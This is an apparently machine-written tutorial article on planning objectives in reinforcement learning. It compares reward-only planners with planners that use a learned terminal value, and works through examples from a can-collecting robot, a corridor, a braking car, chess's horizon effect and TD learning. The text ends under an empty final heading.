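# Reward functions and value functions as planning objectives in reinforcement learning

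## Rewards, returns, value functions and planning with a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that takes actions, learns by trial and error how to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Some agents also plan by simulating several courses of action before acting and picking the one that scores best. The simulation has to stop at some point, so the score can either count only the rewards that arrive before then or add an estimate, given by a value function, of the rewards that would come afterwards. Designers of planners for robots, games and heating systems all have to make this choice.

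### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook of the field, describes an office robot that collects empty soda cans and runs on a rechargeable battery. At every step, the robot's control program reads the state, which is the information it uses to make its decision. Here the state is just the battery level, high or low. The program then chooses an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (if the battery is low) return to base and recharge. After each action it receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward is 1 for each can, 0 for recharging, and −3 for a search that drains the battery, because somebody has to rescue the robot. The reward function r(s, a) gives the average reward for taking action a in state s.

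A state must include everything from the past that would help predict the future. This requirement is the Markov property, which gives the Markov decision process its name. Two battery levels don't meet it for a real robot, because a battery that has just dropped to "low" will last longer than one that is almost empty, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

A policy is a rule that chooses actions from states. "Always wait" is a policy, and so is "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". To compare policies, the agent needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and that number is the return:

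$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. It is used partly because, without it, a robot that works indefinitely would accumulate an infinite total reward, and all decent policies would tie. With γ = 0.9, a robot that waits forever and receives one can per step has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic" in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

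### From rewards to values

A return describes one particular run of events, while a value function gives the average return over the runs that could follow from a state. V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π. The value of a state depends on the policy. For example, a low battery has a value of 10 for the robot that always waits, and a higher value for a robot that behaves better. V\* and Q\* are the values under the best policy.

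In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto liken rewards to pleasure and pain, and values to a more farsighted judgement of how well things stand. Values are secondary because they only predict rewards, but Sutton and Barto hold that decisions should rest on values, since the states with the highest value lead to the most reward in the long run. Values are harder to determine, however, because rewards come directly from the environment, while the agent has to estimate values and keep revising the estimates.

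Control engineers usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, so they reverse the sign of the value function and call it the "cost-to-go" (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*). *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "terminal cost" for an estimate of the cost-to-go at the end of a plan. Economists use the same function in problems of saving and spending.

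The central fact about V\* is an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s') \,\right]$$

The equation replaces an endless sum of rewards with the reward for one action plus γ times the average value of the next state. The value of the current state is this total for the action that makes it largest. Here s' is the next state, and 𝔼 is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

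Sutton and Barto leave the robot's probabilities as symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Searching finds two cans per step and waiting brings one. A search that begins on a high battery leaves it low half the time. A search that begins on a low battery drains it completely half the time, and the robot then gets a reward of −3 and is rescued and recharged. The average reward for searching on a low battery is therefore half of 2 plus half of −3, or −0.5. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation gives one equation for each battery level, and their solution is V\*(high) ≈ 13.79 and V\*(low) ≈ 12.41.

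The equation sets V\*(low) to the largest of three totals, one for each action. With a low battery, recharging earns nothing now and leads to a high battery, for a total of 0.9 × 13.79 = 12.41. Waiting earns 1 and leaves the battery low, for 1 + 0.9 × 12.41 = 12.17. Searching comes to 11.29. These totals are the actions' Q\* values, so the best policy is to recharge when the battery is low.

The Bellman equation is easy to solve for two states, but backgammon has about 10^20. Sutton and Barto estimated that solving the equation for backgammon would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Practical agents therefore use an approximate value function, V̂, learned from experience.

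### Planning with a learned model

To evaluate actions before taking them, an agent needs a model that predicts their consequences. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most common kind, the forward model, which takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. The agent records its states and actions and the states that follow, and a network learns to predict the next state from this data by ordinary supervised learning. The network usually also predicts the reward, a single number that tends to be easier to predict than the next state.

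A model also lets an agent go back to the same starting point and try another action, as often as its computing budget allows. When acting in the world, the agent has to carry on from wherever its last action left it.

Engineers have used predictive models for control since the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with handwritten equations. Learned models now commonly combine an encoder, which compresses an observation such as a camera image into a short list of numbers, with a predictor, which computes how an action changes that list (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026, *stable-worldmodel*). The "states" that the planner simulates are these lists, which the system never needs to turn back into images.

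The standard way to act on a model's predictions is receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control (MPC). Starting from the current state, the planner proposes a batch of candidate action sequences, each H steps long, where H is the planning window. It runs each candidate through the model and scores it from the predicted states and rewards. The agent carries out only the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there. The window moves forward one step at a time, which is why the method is called receding-horizon control.

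Planners differ in how they generate candidate action sequences. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) starts with random shooting, which tries random sequences and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method samples sequences from a Gaussian distribution, refits the distribution to the highest-scoring ones, and repeats. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a related method that starts each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. All of these methods need a score for each candidate, and they favor sequences that score highly, whatever the score measures.

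Frequent replanning limits the damage from wrong predictions, but it does not make a fixed sequence of actions equivalent to a policy, which chooses each action based on the current state. Murphy gives an example with two moves. Going up leads with equal probability to one of two states, each of which requires a different second move to earn 30; the wrong move earns nothing. Going down always earns 20. Any fixed sequence that begins with "up" averages 15, so the planner goes down. An agent that could choose its second move after seeing the state would go up and earn 30 every time. Replanning after the first move doesn't help, because the planner has already gone down. The loss is smaller where outcomes are nearly deterministic, as in much of robotics.

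*ADAPT* (2026) describes a controller for a building's heating and cooling that runs this loop. Its learned model predicts indoor conditions over the next six steps, the planner refines its candidates in three rounds, and the controller applies one action before starting over.

### Two ways to score a plan

A reward-only planner adds up the discounted rewards inside the window and counts nothing after it:

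$$J_{\text{reward}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The alternative adds a terminal value, an estimate of the return from the last simulated state onwards:

$$J_{\text{value}} = J_{\text{reward}} + \gamma^H\, \hat V(s_H)$$

The factor γ^H is there because those later rewards start H steps away.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) uses the first score, without discounting. The earlier planner PETS also has no terminal value, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The heating controller uses the second score, as does TD-MPC, a widely used planning agent for simulated robots. *DPMPC* (2026) presents a terminal value estimate as a standard part of planners in TD-MPC's family. The terminal term can be a state value V̂(s_H), or a Q value for the last state and an action that a policy network proposes there,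 which is the form *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) gives for TD-MPC. Murphy's version of the formula omits the factor γ^H. With γ = 0.99 and a window of six steps, that factor is about 0.94, so omitting it changes little, but it would change a good deal with a long window or a smaller γ.

An action's immediate reward, the sum of rewards over a window, and the action's value are easy to confuse, because each can be taken as a measure of how good the action is. The table below gives all three for the robot with a low battery. The middle column uses the best fixed two-step plan that begins with the given action.

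| First action | Immediate reward | Best two-step reward sum | Value, Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 1.9 | 12.17 |
| Recharge | 0 | 1.8 | 12.41 |
| Search | −0.5 | 0.4 | 11.29 |

Waiting has the highest immediate reward and, by a small margin, the highest two-step sum. Recharging has the highest value, because a full battery leads to more reward after the second step. Adding the terminal value to the two-step plans puts recharging first. Waiting twice scores 1.9 + 0.81 × 12.41 ≈ 11.96, while recharging and then searching scores 1.8 + 0.81 × 13.10 ≈ 12.41, where 13.10 is the average value of the high and low battery states that can follow the search.

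The word "myopic" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic because its goal includes only the immediate reward, whereas *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) uses the word for behaviour caused by short planning windows, even when the goal includes rewards far in the future. The paper's planner also applies its learned value at every waypoint along the simulated path, not only at the end. The sum may steer a vehicle well, but it doesn't estimate the return. Each value already includes all the rewards that follow it, so adding up values along a path counts the same rewards several times.

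If the model and V̂ are both exact, a window of one step is enough. With H = 1 and V̂ = V\*, the second score is the bracketed expression in the Bellman equation, and the action that maximises it is optimal for the long run because V\* already accounts for everything that can happen later. With exact Q\*, the agent does not need a model because it can choose the action with the highest value. The reward-only score, by contrast, needs a window long enough to include every reward that matters.

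Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy over a finite horizon generally changes as the end approaches, unless the terminal term is V\*. For example, a robot with a low battery should wait when two steps remain but recharge when three remain, although the office has not changed. Simulating more than one step is therefore a way to compensate for errors in V̂, but each extra step relies on the learned model's predictions, which also contain errors.

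## Why a planner that counts only reward is short-sighted

A reward-only planner drops the last term of the value-based score, γ^H V̂(s_H). Dropping it amounts to assuming that all the states in which the plans could end are worth the same. This is a weaker assumption than that nothing after the planning window is worth anything, and it is easier to overlook.

### What stopping at H assumes

If every end state has the same terminal value c, the score of every H-step plan changes by γ^H c. The ranking of the plans stays the same, so the planner takes the same action whether c is 0, 50 or −1,000. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) uses the same fact in control theory, shifting a terminal cost by a constant without changing the control problem.

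So the size of V\* at the end of the window doesn't matter, only how much V\* differs between the end states that the planner can reach. Take two plans, A and B, that collect discounted rewards R_A and R_B inside the window and end in states s_A and s_B. If the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards, A beats B by

$$(R_A - R_B) + \gamma^H \left( V^*(s_A) - V^*(s_B) \right).$$

A reward-only planner computes the first bracketed term and ignores the second. It picks the wrong plan when the second term has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude.

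### A corridor with a prize at the end

An agent stands in room s0 of a corridor, with γ = 0.9. Each step it stays there gives a reward of 1. If it walks, the first five actions take it through rooms s1 to s5 with no reward, and the sixth gives a reward of 30 and ends the episode. The discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for staying forever and 0.9⁵ × 30 ≈ 17.71 for leaving at once, so the agent should leave.

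A reward-only planner with a three-step window chooses to stay, because staying earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 within the window and walking earns 0. At the next step the agent is still in s0, so the planner solves the same problem again and stays forever. Frequent replanning helps when a model's predictions are wrong, but it doesn't help here because every prediction was correct.

| Planner | Staying throughout the window | Walking at once | Action |
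|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, H = 3 | 2.71 | 0 | Stay |
| Reward only, H = 5 | 4.10 | 0 | Stay |
| Reward only, H = 6 | 4.69 | 17.71 | Leave |
| Exact V\* at the end, H = 1 | 16.94 | 17.71 | Leave |

Lengthening the planning window from three steps to five makes staying look even better, but extending it to six reverses the decision. A designer who tried windows of three, four and five steps would see no sign that a longer one would help.

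With exact values, a planner needs to look only one step ahead to choose the best action, as the Bellman equation implies. The value of s1 is 0.9⁴ × 30 ≈ 19.68, so walking scores 0.9 × 19.68 ≈ 17.71, while staying scores 1 + 0.9 × 17.71 ≈ 16.94. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) notes that a window of any length also suffices when V\* is the terminal term.

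A rough value estimate would also be enough here. After three steps, a walking agent is in s3, where V\* is 24.30, and a staying agent is in s0, where V\* is 17.71. The difference of 6.59, discounted by 0.9³, is 4.80, which outweighs the 2.71 that staying earns in those three steps. An estimate that put s3 only 4 points above s0 would still rank walking first, even if both estimated values were far too high or too low.

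If staying gave no reward, every plan of five steps or fewer would score 0, and the short-window planner would have no reason to prefer walking. In *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, Hatch and Boots (2021) identify tasks with rare rewards and tasks of reaching a goal as the ones where a short window does the most harm.

### When an episode can end inside the window

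The argument about constants requires plans of equal length. If a plan ends the episode before step H, its remaining value is exactly zero, so no constant belongs in its score. The constant is then added only to the scores of plans still running at step H, and setting it to 0 means assuming that those plans have nothing more to gain or lose.

When rewards are positive, ignoring reward beyond the window undervalues carrying on. If the corridor's prize is lowered to 12, leaving is worth 0.9⁵ × 12 ≈ 7.09 and staying forever is still worth 10, so the agent should stay. Planners with windows of up to five steps do stay, but only because the prize is out of range. With H = 6, the planner leaves because leaving scores 7.09 and six steps of staying score only 4.69, so a longer window can give a worse decision. With H = 7, it can also consider staying once and then leaving, which scores 1 + 0.9 ×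 7.09 ≈ 7.38. It therefore stays, and because it makes the same comparison at every step, it never leaves, which happens to be right.

A planner that counts only reward treats everything after its last step as worth zero, which is too optimistic when rewards are negative. Suppose that each step in a room gives a reward of −1, while opening a door gives −5 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth −10 and leaving is worth −5. But a three-step planner compares −2.71 for staying with −5 for leaving, so it never opens the door. *Hybrid Planning for Dynamic Multimodal Stochastic Shortest Paths* (2019), where every reward is zero or negative, adds a terminal penalty to every state in which the agent has not reached its target. Plans that reach the target within the horizon then rank above plans that collect more reward but don't reach it.

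### A cost that arrives after the window

In the corridor, the agent can still correct its mistake later and lose only some time. Some mistakes leave no such chance.

A car is travelling at its top speed of 5 cells per step, and each step it can reduce its speed by at most 1. A wall stands 13 cells ahead. The planner looks two steps ahead and receives 1 point per cell travelled and −100 for hitting the wall. If the car keeps its speed, it covers 5 + 5 = 10 cells, stops short of the wall within those two steps, and scores 10. If it brakes, it covers 4 + 3 = 7 cells and scores 7, so the planner keeps the car at top speed.

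After that first move the car is 8 cells from the wall. Stopping from a speed of 5 takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells, so the car will crash whatever the planner does next. The reward function included the −100 penalty, but no plan the planner simulated from 13 cells ran long enough to reach it.

From 13 cells away, a four-step window would have been enough. Any plan that keeps its speed on the first move covers at least 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 cells in four steps, so it hits the wall inside the window and the planner rejects it. A three-step window would have been too short, because such a plan could cover only 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 cells and not reach the wall.

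Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, works through the same problem for a cart. A cart moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. If it is only 0.15 metres from breaching its safety distance, no command can prevent the breach, however often the controller replans.

### The horizon effect in chess programs

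Programmers of game-playing machines faced this problem early, because chess is far too large to search to the end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that there are about 10^120 possible continuations from the opening position. A machine that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Shannon's answer was to search a few moves ahead and then apply an "evaluation function" to the positions at the end. This function resembles a terminal value written by hand. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of legal moves. Shannon wanted it to measure advantages that would last beyond the moves the machine had calculated. Nim, a game played with piles of matches, has an exact evaluation function, which lets a machine play perfectly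 by looking one move ahead.

Chess has no such exact function, and Shannon knew that an approximate one could mislead. If the search stops just after White captures a queen, White seems to be a queen ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore proposed following exchanges and checks until the position settled before evaluating it.

Later programs did something like this and still made strange mistakes. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) traced them to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search, which he named the horizon effect. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), gives a fuller account.

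In one of the thesis's examples, Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. The program, playing White, searches three plies, a ply being one move by one player. If the bishop retreats, Black advances a pawn, and the program finds that the bishop is lost. It then tries pushing a pawn to threaten a knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three plies. Beyond that depth the program searches only captures, and the move that traps the bishop is not a capture, so the evaluation counts the bishop as safe. The program therefore pushes the pawn, which loses the pawn without saving the bishop.

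On its next turn the program can do the same with a more valuable piece, giving up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss by another move. Berliner had watched programs do this five or six times in a row and turn a clearly better position into a hopeless one. In his thesis he calls this the negative horizon effect, because the delaying moves push a loss past the end of the search.

In the positive horizon effect, by contrast, the program takes a gain too early. In another example, White has a pawn close to promotion, and two quiet bishop moves would force its promotion to a queen. A three-ply search can't reach that far, so the program advances the pawn immediately and wins only a knight for it, which makes the game much harder to win.

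Searching a little deeper only partly solved the problem. Some programs of the time extended their preferred line by two plies, which exposed threats that needed one more move, but they still missed threats that needed two. Nearly two decades later, in a 1992 article quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still described the effect as an "unresolved defect" of chess programs.

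These chess programs all used an evaluation function, so they did not plan on reward alone. But the function gave a trapped bishop the same score as a safe one, so on that point the search behaved as if it had no terminal value. Adding a terminal value removes short-sightedness only about the differences that the value captures.

### When reward alone is enough

Value iteration, a standard way of solving the Bellman equation, shows when a planner can do without a terminal value. It sets the value of every state to 0, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After H rounds, the value of each state is the largest total reward the agent can expect from that state in H steps. A reward-only planner maximises the same quantity, except that it chooses a fixed sequence of actions rather than a policy. If the best action no longer changes after a few rounds, a planner that looks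 that many steps ahead will find it. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes this as the key idea behind model predictive control. In the corridor, the best action in s0 changes at the sixth round.

A planner that counts only reward can do well when the reward tracks progress. If the corridor gave a reward of 2 for every room nearer the exit, even a one-step planner would leave. A robot rewarded for running forward is in a similar position, as long as running fast now doesn't reduce the reward it can earn later. But a reward for reducing the straight-line distance to a target doesn't always track progress. The robot can get stuck in a dead end, because every way out begins by moving away from the target. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) lists such traps, called local minima, among the effects of a finite window.

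Reward can also be enough when the consequences of an action fit inside the window. Lee advises making the window long enough to cover the important consequences of the first action, such as the time a vehicle needs to lose its momentum or a robot arm needs to get around an obstacle. For one class of linear systems, *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) derives a minimum window length that guarantees stability without any terminal condition.

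Reiter and colleagues note that engineers often set the terminal cost to zero, and that the quality of the terminal term matters less as the planning window grows. However, longer windows take more computation, and planners that sample action sequences perform poorly over them. Discounting also shrinks the terminal term's weight, γ^H, but only slowly. The weight falls to 1% after 44 steps when γ = 0.9, and after 459 steps when γ = 0.99.

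The remaining case is an agent that can recover quickly from any state. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the agent can get from any state to any other within k steps. From a bad state it can always go to the best one and carry on from there, so the bad state's value is at least γ^k times the best state's value. Since no value can exceed R/(1 − γ), the two differ by at most

$$(1 - \gamma^k)\,\frac{R}{1-\gamma} = R\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) \le kR.$$

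A planner that counts only reward treats all end states as equally valuable. This is nearly true if the agent can get from any state to any other in a few steps, but a crashed car can't return to the road.

Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019), in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, tested planners on simulated robots that are not reset after a fall. One of them, the one-legged Hopper, earns reward for matching a target speed that changes from time to time. The planner had an exact simulator, so model error did not affect the results. It planned for near-term reward and matched the target speed very closely, but the robot occasionally fell. The robot usually got up again but lost reward while it was on the ground.

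Lu and colleagues compare such a planner with one that has an unlimited window and split its loss into a short-term part, the reward missed inside the window, and a long-term part, γ^H times the difference in value between the states where the two planners end up. Hopper's falls belong to the long-term part. With changing target speeds, the reward-only planner averaged −0.30 per step, while POLO, a planner with a learned terminal value, averaged 0.57. On a simulated humanoid with a fixed target speed and an unchanging body, they scored 1.88 and 1.86.

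The humanoid result probably arose because the window was long enough for the planner to keep the humanoid upright, so the value of the end state added little. Easy recovery doesn't explain the result, since the humanoid can hardly get up after falling on its face.

### Terminal constraints and terminal costs

Control engineers know short-sightedness mainly as a problem of stability. Lee gives a small example in which a controller should keep a number x near zero. At each step x becomes ax + u, where a is greater than 1 and u is the controller's input. Without input, x grows without limit. The controller plans one step ahead and minimises ½qx² + ½ru², a penalty on the current x plus a penalty on effort. It can't change the current x, so it minimises the total penalty by choosing u = 0. It does this at every step, so x keeps growing.

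Adding a terminal cost of ½s(x′)², where x′ is the next state, gives the controller a reason to act. The best input then gives x′ = arx/(r + s), so x shrinks only if s is greater than r(a − 1). With a = 1.2 and r = 1, this threshold is 0.2. A terminal weight of 0.1 still lets x grow by about 9% per step, while a weight of 0.5 shrinks it by 20% per step. Lee warns against simply choosing a huge weight, because this guarantees nothing in systems with limits and nonlinear behaviour.

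A terminal constraint works differently. Instead of scoring the end states, it rejects every plan that ends outside a chosen set. Engineers choose the set so that a simple backup controller can take over safely anywhere inside it. Lee gives three conditions:

- Inside the set, the backup controller respects all the limits on states and actions.
- The backup controller never takes the system out of the set.
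- With each step of the backup controller, the terminal cost falls by at least the cost of that step.

For the car, the set contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop, and the backup controller brakes. With this constraint, the two-step planner brakes at once when the car is 13 cells from the wall, although the crash is still outside its window. If the car kept its speed for one step and then braked, it would be 4 cells from the wall at speed 4 and would need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop, so the constraint rules out that plan. Braking on both steps moves the car 4 cells and then 3, which leaves it 6 cells from the wall at speed 3, and it then needs only 2 + 1 = 3 cells to stop.

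The constraint also protects the car at later steps. After the car has carried out the first action of a valid plan, the rest of the plan followed by one backup action is a valid plan for the new state, so the planner can always find at least one if the model is exact. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility. The third condition requires the new plan's cost to be no more than the old plan's cost minus the cost of the step just taken. Under some further conditions, this decrease in cost brings the system to its target.

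Hardt and Recht use much the same argument in terms of reward. Their planner must end every plan in the state and action that pay the most, R_max. They prove that its average reward over T steps is at least

$$\frac{Q_{0\to H} - H R_{\max}}{T} + \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{idle}}\right],$$

where Q_{0→H} is the best total for the first plan, and R_idle is the reward for doing nothing for one step straight after the best state. The first term is the price of getting there, and it disappears as T grows. Hardt and Recht present terminal conditions as a protection against a planner "being too greedy and driving the system into a bad state".

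This protection can leave the agent without a valid plan. If the corridor agent with H = 3 had to end every plan at the exit, it would have no valid plan in s0, since the exit is six steps away. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* notes that terminal constraints generally reduce the set of starting states from which the controller works, and that a large set typically requires a long planning window.

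Some designs therefore omit the terminal constraint. Limon, Alamo and colleagues (2006), in *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint*, derive a region of states in which stability is guaranteed without it. Schulze Darup and Cannon, in *A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability*, use the terminal set and cost only at the design stage, to calculate how long the planning window must be for the controller to work without them.

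A safe set also doesn't identify which safe state is best. In the corridor, s0 is safe, so a constraint that every plan end in a safe state would let the agent stay there forever, earning 1 per step and never reaching the prize. A three-step planner will leave s0 only if its terminal value for s3 is far enough above its terminal value for s0.

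## How a value function is learned, and whose future it predicts

The terminal values in the corridor came from solving the Bellman equation exactly. A practical agent starts with an untrained network V̂ and a store of recorded experience, called replay data. Training repeatedly picks a recorded state s, computes a target for V̂(s), and moves V̂(s) a little towards it. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the target.

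### Targets from complete returns

Monte Carlo learning uses the return that the agent actually collected. After an episode ends, the training program works backwards through the record, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and fits V̂ to these sums by ordinary regression.

The target is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average for the policy that produced the episode. A single return can still be far from the average because it includes the randomness of every later step. If each of 100 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the undiscounted return has a standard deviation of 10. The agent must also wait for the episode to end, so this method doesn't work for tasks that never end.

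### Targets one step away

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, waits for only one step. It keeps the first reward and lets the current estimate stand in for everything after it:

$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s) \,\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that one update closes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the bracketed quantity, the TD error, as the difference between the old estimate and a one-step improved estimate. The update is a form of bootstrapping because its target contains an estimate.

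In a chain of four states, A, B, C and D, the agent moves from A to D without reward, and the step out of D earns 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. All estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5.

In the first episode, the steps out of A, B and C earn no reward and lead to states with an estimate of 0, so their targets are 0. The step out of D has a target of 1, which moves D's estimate to 0.5. In the second episode, C's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which moves its estimate to 0.225.

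| After episode | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| True value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's effect spreads back one state per episode and reaches A in the fourth. Until then, a planner at A with a one-step window adds a terminal value of 0 and is as short-sighted as one without a terminal value. Updating the states in reverse order would carry the effect from D to A within one episode, but A's estimate would still be only 0.046, because each update moves an estimate only halfway to its target. Monte Carlo learning with the same α would give A an estimate of 0.365 after one episode and 0.683 after four.

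This chain has no randomness, so it doesn't show the strengths of TD learning. A TD target has low variance because it contains only one random reward and one random next state. It is biased because it uses the estimate V̂(s′), which is wrong early in training and improves over time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Sutton showed on a five-state random walk that TD learning converged faster than Monte Carlo learning and with less data.

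*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) identifies one reason for the lower variance, which is that TD learning pools experience. Suppose that 10 recorded episodes enter a room from the north and 1,000 enter it from the south. Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of the northern approach from 10 returns. TD learning estimates it from the value of the room, which is learned from all 1,010 episodes. Pan and Schölkopf prove that, in the long run, the variance of TD estimates is no higher than that of Monte Carlo estimates. Their proof assumes a fixed policy and a table with a separate entry for each state. A neural network doesn't use such a table, and the policy usually changes during training. The advantage disappears when every episode passes through the same next state, as in the chain, because there is nothing to pool.

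### Targets several steps away

A k-step target keeps k rewards and then bootstraps:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k \hat V(s_k)$$

Pan and Schölkopf describe a 2000 bound by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh on the error of value estimates updated toward k-step targets. After each round of updates, the largest error is at most γ^k times the previous largest error, plus a sampling error. With γ = 0.99, a one-step target can carry over 99% of the old error each round, and a 64-step target about 53%. But the sampling error grows with k because longer targets include more random rewards.

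Designers who don't want to settle on one k can blend all of them. The λ-return does this with a number λ between 0 and 1:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma \left[ (1-\lambda)\, \hat V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, R^\lambda_{t+1} \right]$$

With λ = 0 this is the one-step TD target, and with λ = 1 it is the Monte Carlo return. For values in between, it averages the k-step targets, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step. In the first episode of the chain, λ = 0.95 gives A a target of 0.625, compared with 0 for one-step TD and 0.729 for Monte Carlo.

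Besides adding noise, a longer target includes more rewards that result from the recorded actions, and the agent that chose those actions may have been a poor one.

### A value belongs to a policy

The phrase "the value of a state" doesn't specify which policy produces the rewards. A terminal value could predict the return under any of four policies, and each requires a different target for Q̂(s, a).

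| Policy | Target |
|---|---|
| The one that collected the data | The recorded return, or r + γQ̂(s′, a′) with the recorded next action a′ |
| The current policy network | r + γQ̂(s′, a′) with an action a′ that the network proposes now |
| The planner | r plus γ times the score of a fresh plan from s′ |
| The best policy | r + γQ̂(s′, a′) with the action a′ that has the highest estimate |

Bootstrapping with a newly chosen action lets an agent learn about one policy from another policy's data (off-policy learning). It can also lead to overestimation, because the highest estimate is often one that is too high.

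The corridor shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the agent can also walk back towards s0, without reward. The data come from an agent that stays in s0 nine times out of ten and, in every other room, walks on or back with equal probability. That agent's exact values are 8.04 for s0 and 9.61 for s3. The difference, discounted by 0.9³, is 1.14, less than the 2.71 that staying earns in three steps, so a three-step planner with these terminal values stays in s0 forever.

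The planner's terminal value correctly predicts the future of an agent that keeps tossing coins in s3, but the planner itself would go straight to the exit. The same recordings include every move in the corridor, including the one that wins the prize. Training on targets that use the highest estimate would therefore produce V\*, which is 24.30 for s3 and 17.71 for s0, and the planner would leave.

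Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, tested this on simulated robots that walked or manipulated objects. Their system, LOOP, plans with a learned model and a terminal value. One version took its terminal value from SAC, an off-policy algorithm that improves a policy network while learning its values. The other, LOOP-SARSA, estimated the value of the policy that produced the replay data. LOOP with SAC learned from much less experience than SAC alone, while LOOP-SARSA performed poorly. Sikchi and colleagues attribute the failure to training the value function to evaluate a policy instead of to find optimal values. This explanation fits the setting, because the replay data include the agent's worst early attempts. SAC also rewards varied actions, so the two versions may differ in more than the policy being evaluated.

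With better data, the value of the policy that collected it can be good enough. MBOP, a planner that uses this value as its terminal value, scored best on one of the six datasets in the main comparison by Sikchi and colleagues. In *Transitive RL*, Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly their value estimates favoured the better outcomes in a dataset. Plain averaging over the data worked well for a simulated humanoid in a medium-sized maze. In a giant maze, good results required a regression that penalised underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes the estimate towards the best recorded outcomes.

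Ideally, a planner would use the value of its own policy, but estimating that takes more computation. POLO, the planner that kept the Hopper upright, has to run extra searches to compute its value targets. LOOP avoids these searches by learning the value of the policy network instead. The planner still collects the data, however, so the data come from a different policy than the one V̂ describes. Sikchi and colleagues found that LOOP learned poorly unless they kept the planner's actions close to the network's.

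### Values learned from imagined rollouts

An agent with a learned model can also use it to generate training data. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), does this, and *R2-Dreamer* (2026) keeps its procedure. The agent encodes replayed experience into states and rolls the model forward from them under the current policy. It then computes λ-returns from the predicted rewards and fits the value network to them.

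The current policy chooses the actions in an imagined rollout, so even a long target reflects that policy rather than an older one. The rollout stops after a fixed number of steps, and *DiffDreamer* (2026) explains that the learned value at the end of the λ-return reduces the bias from cutting it short. When the model predicts that the episode has ended, a continuation flag in the formula removes all later value.

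A value function trained on imagined trajectories also learns the model's mistakes. If the model predicts a reward that doesn't exist, V̂ will learn to include it. DreamerV3 therefore also trains the value network on real replayed trajectories, with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the imagined ones.

### The discount factor limits foresight

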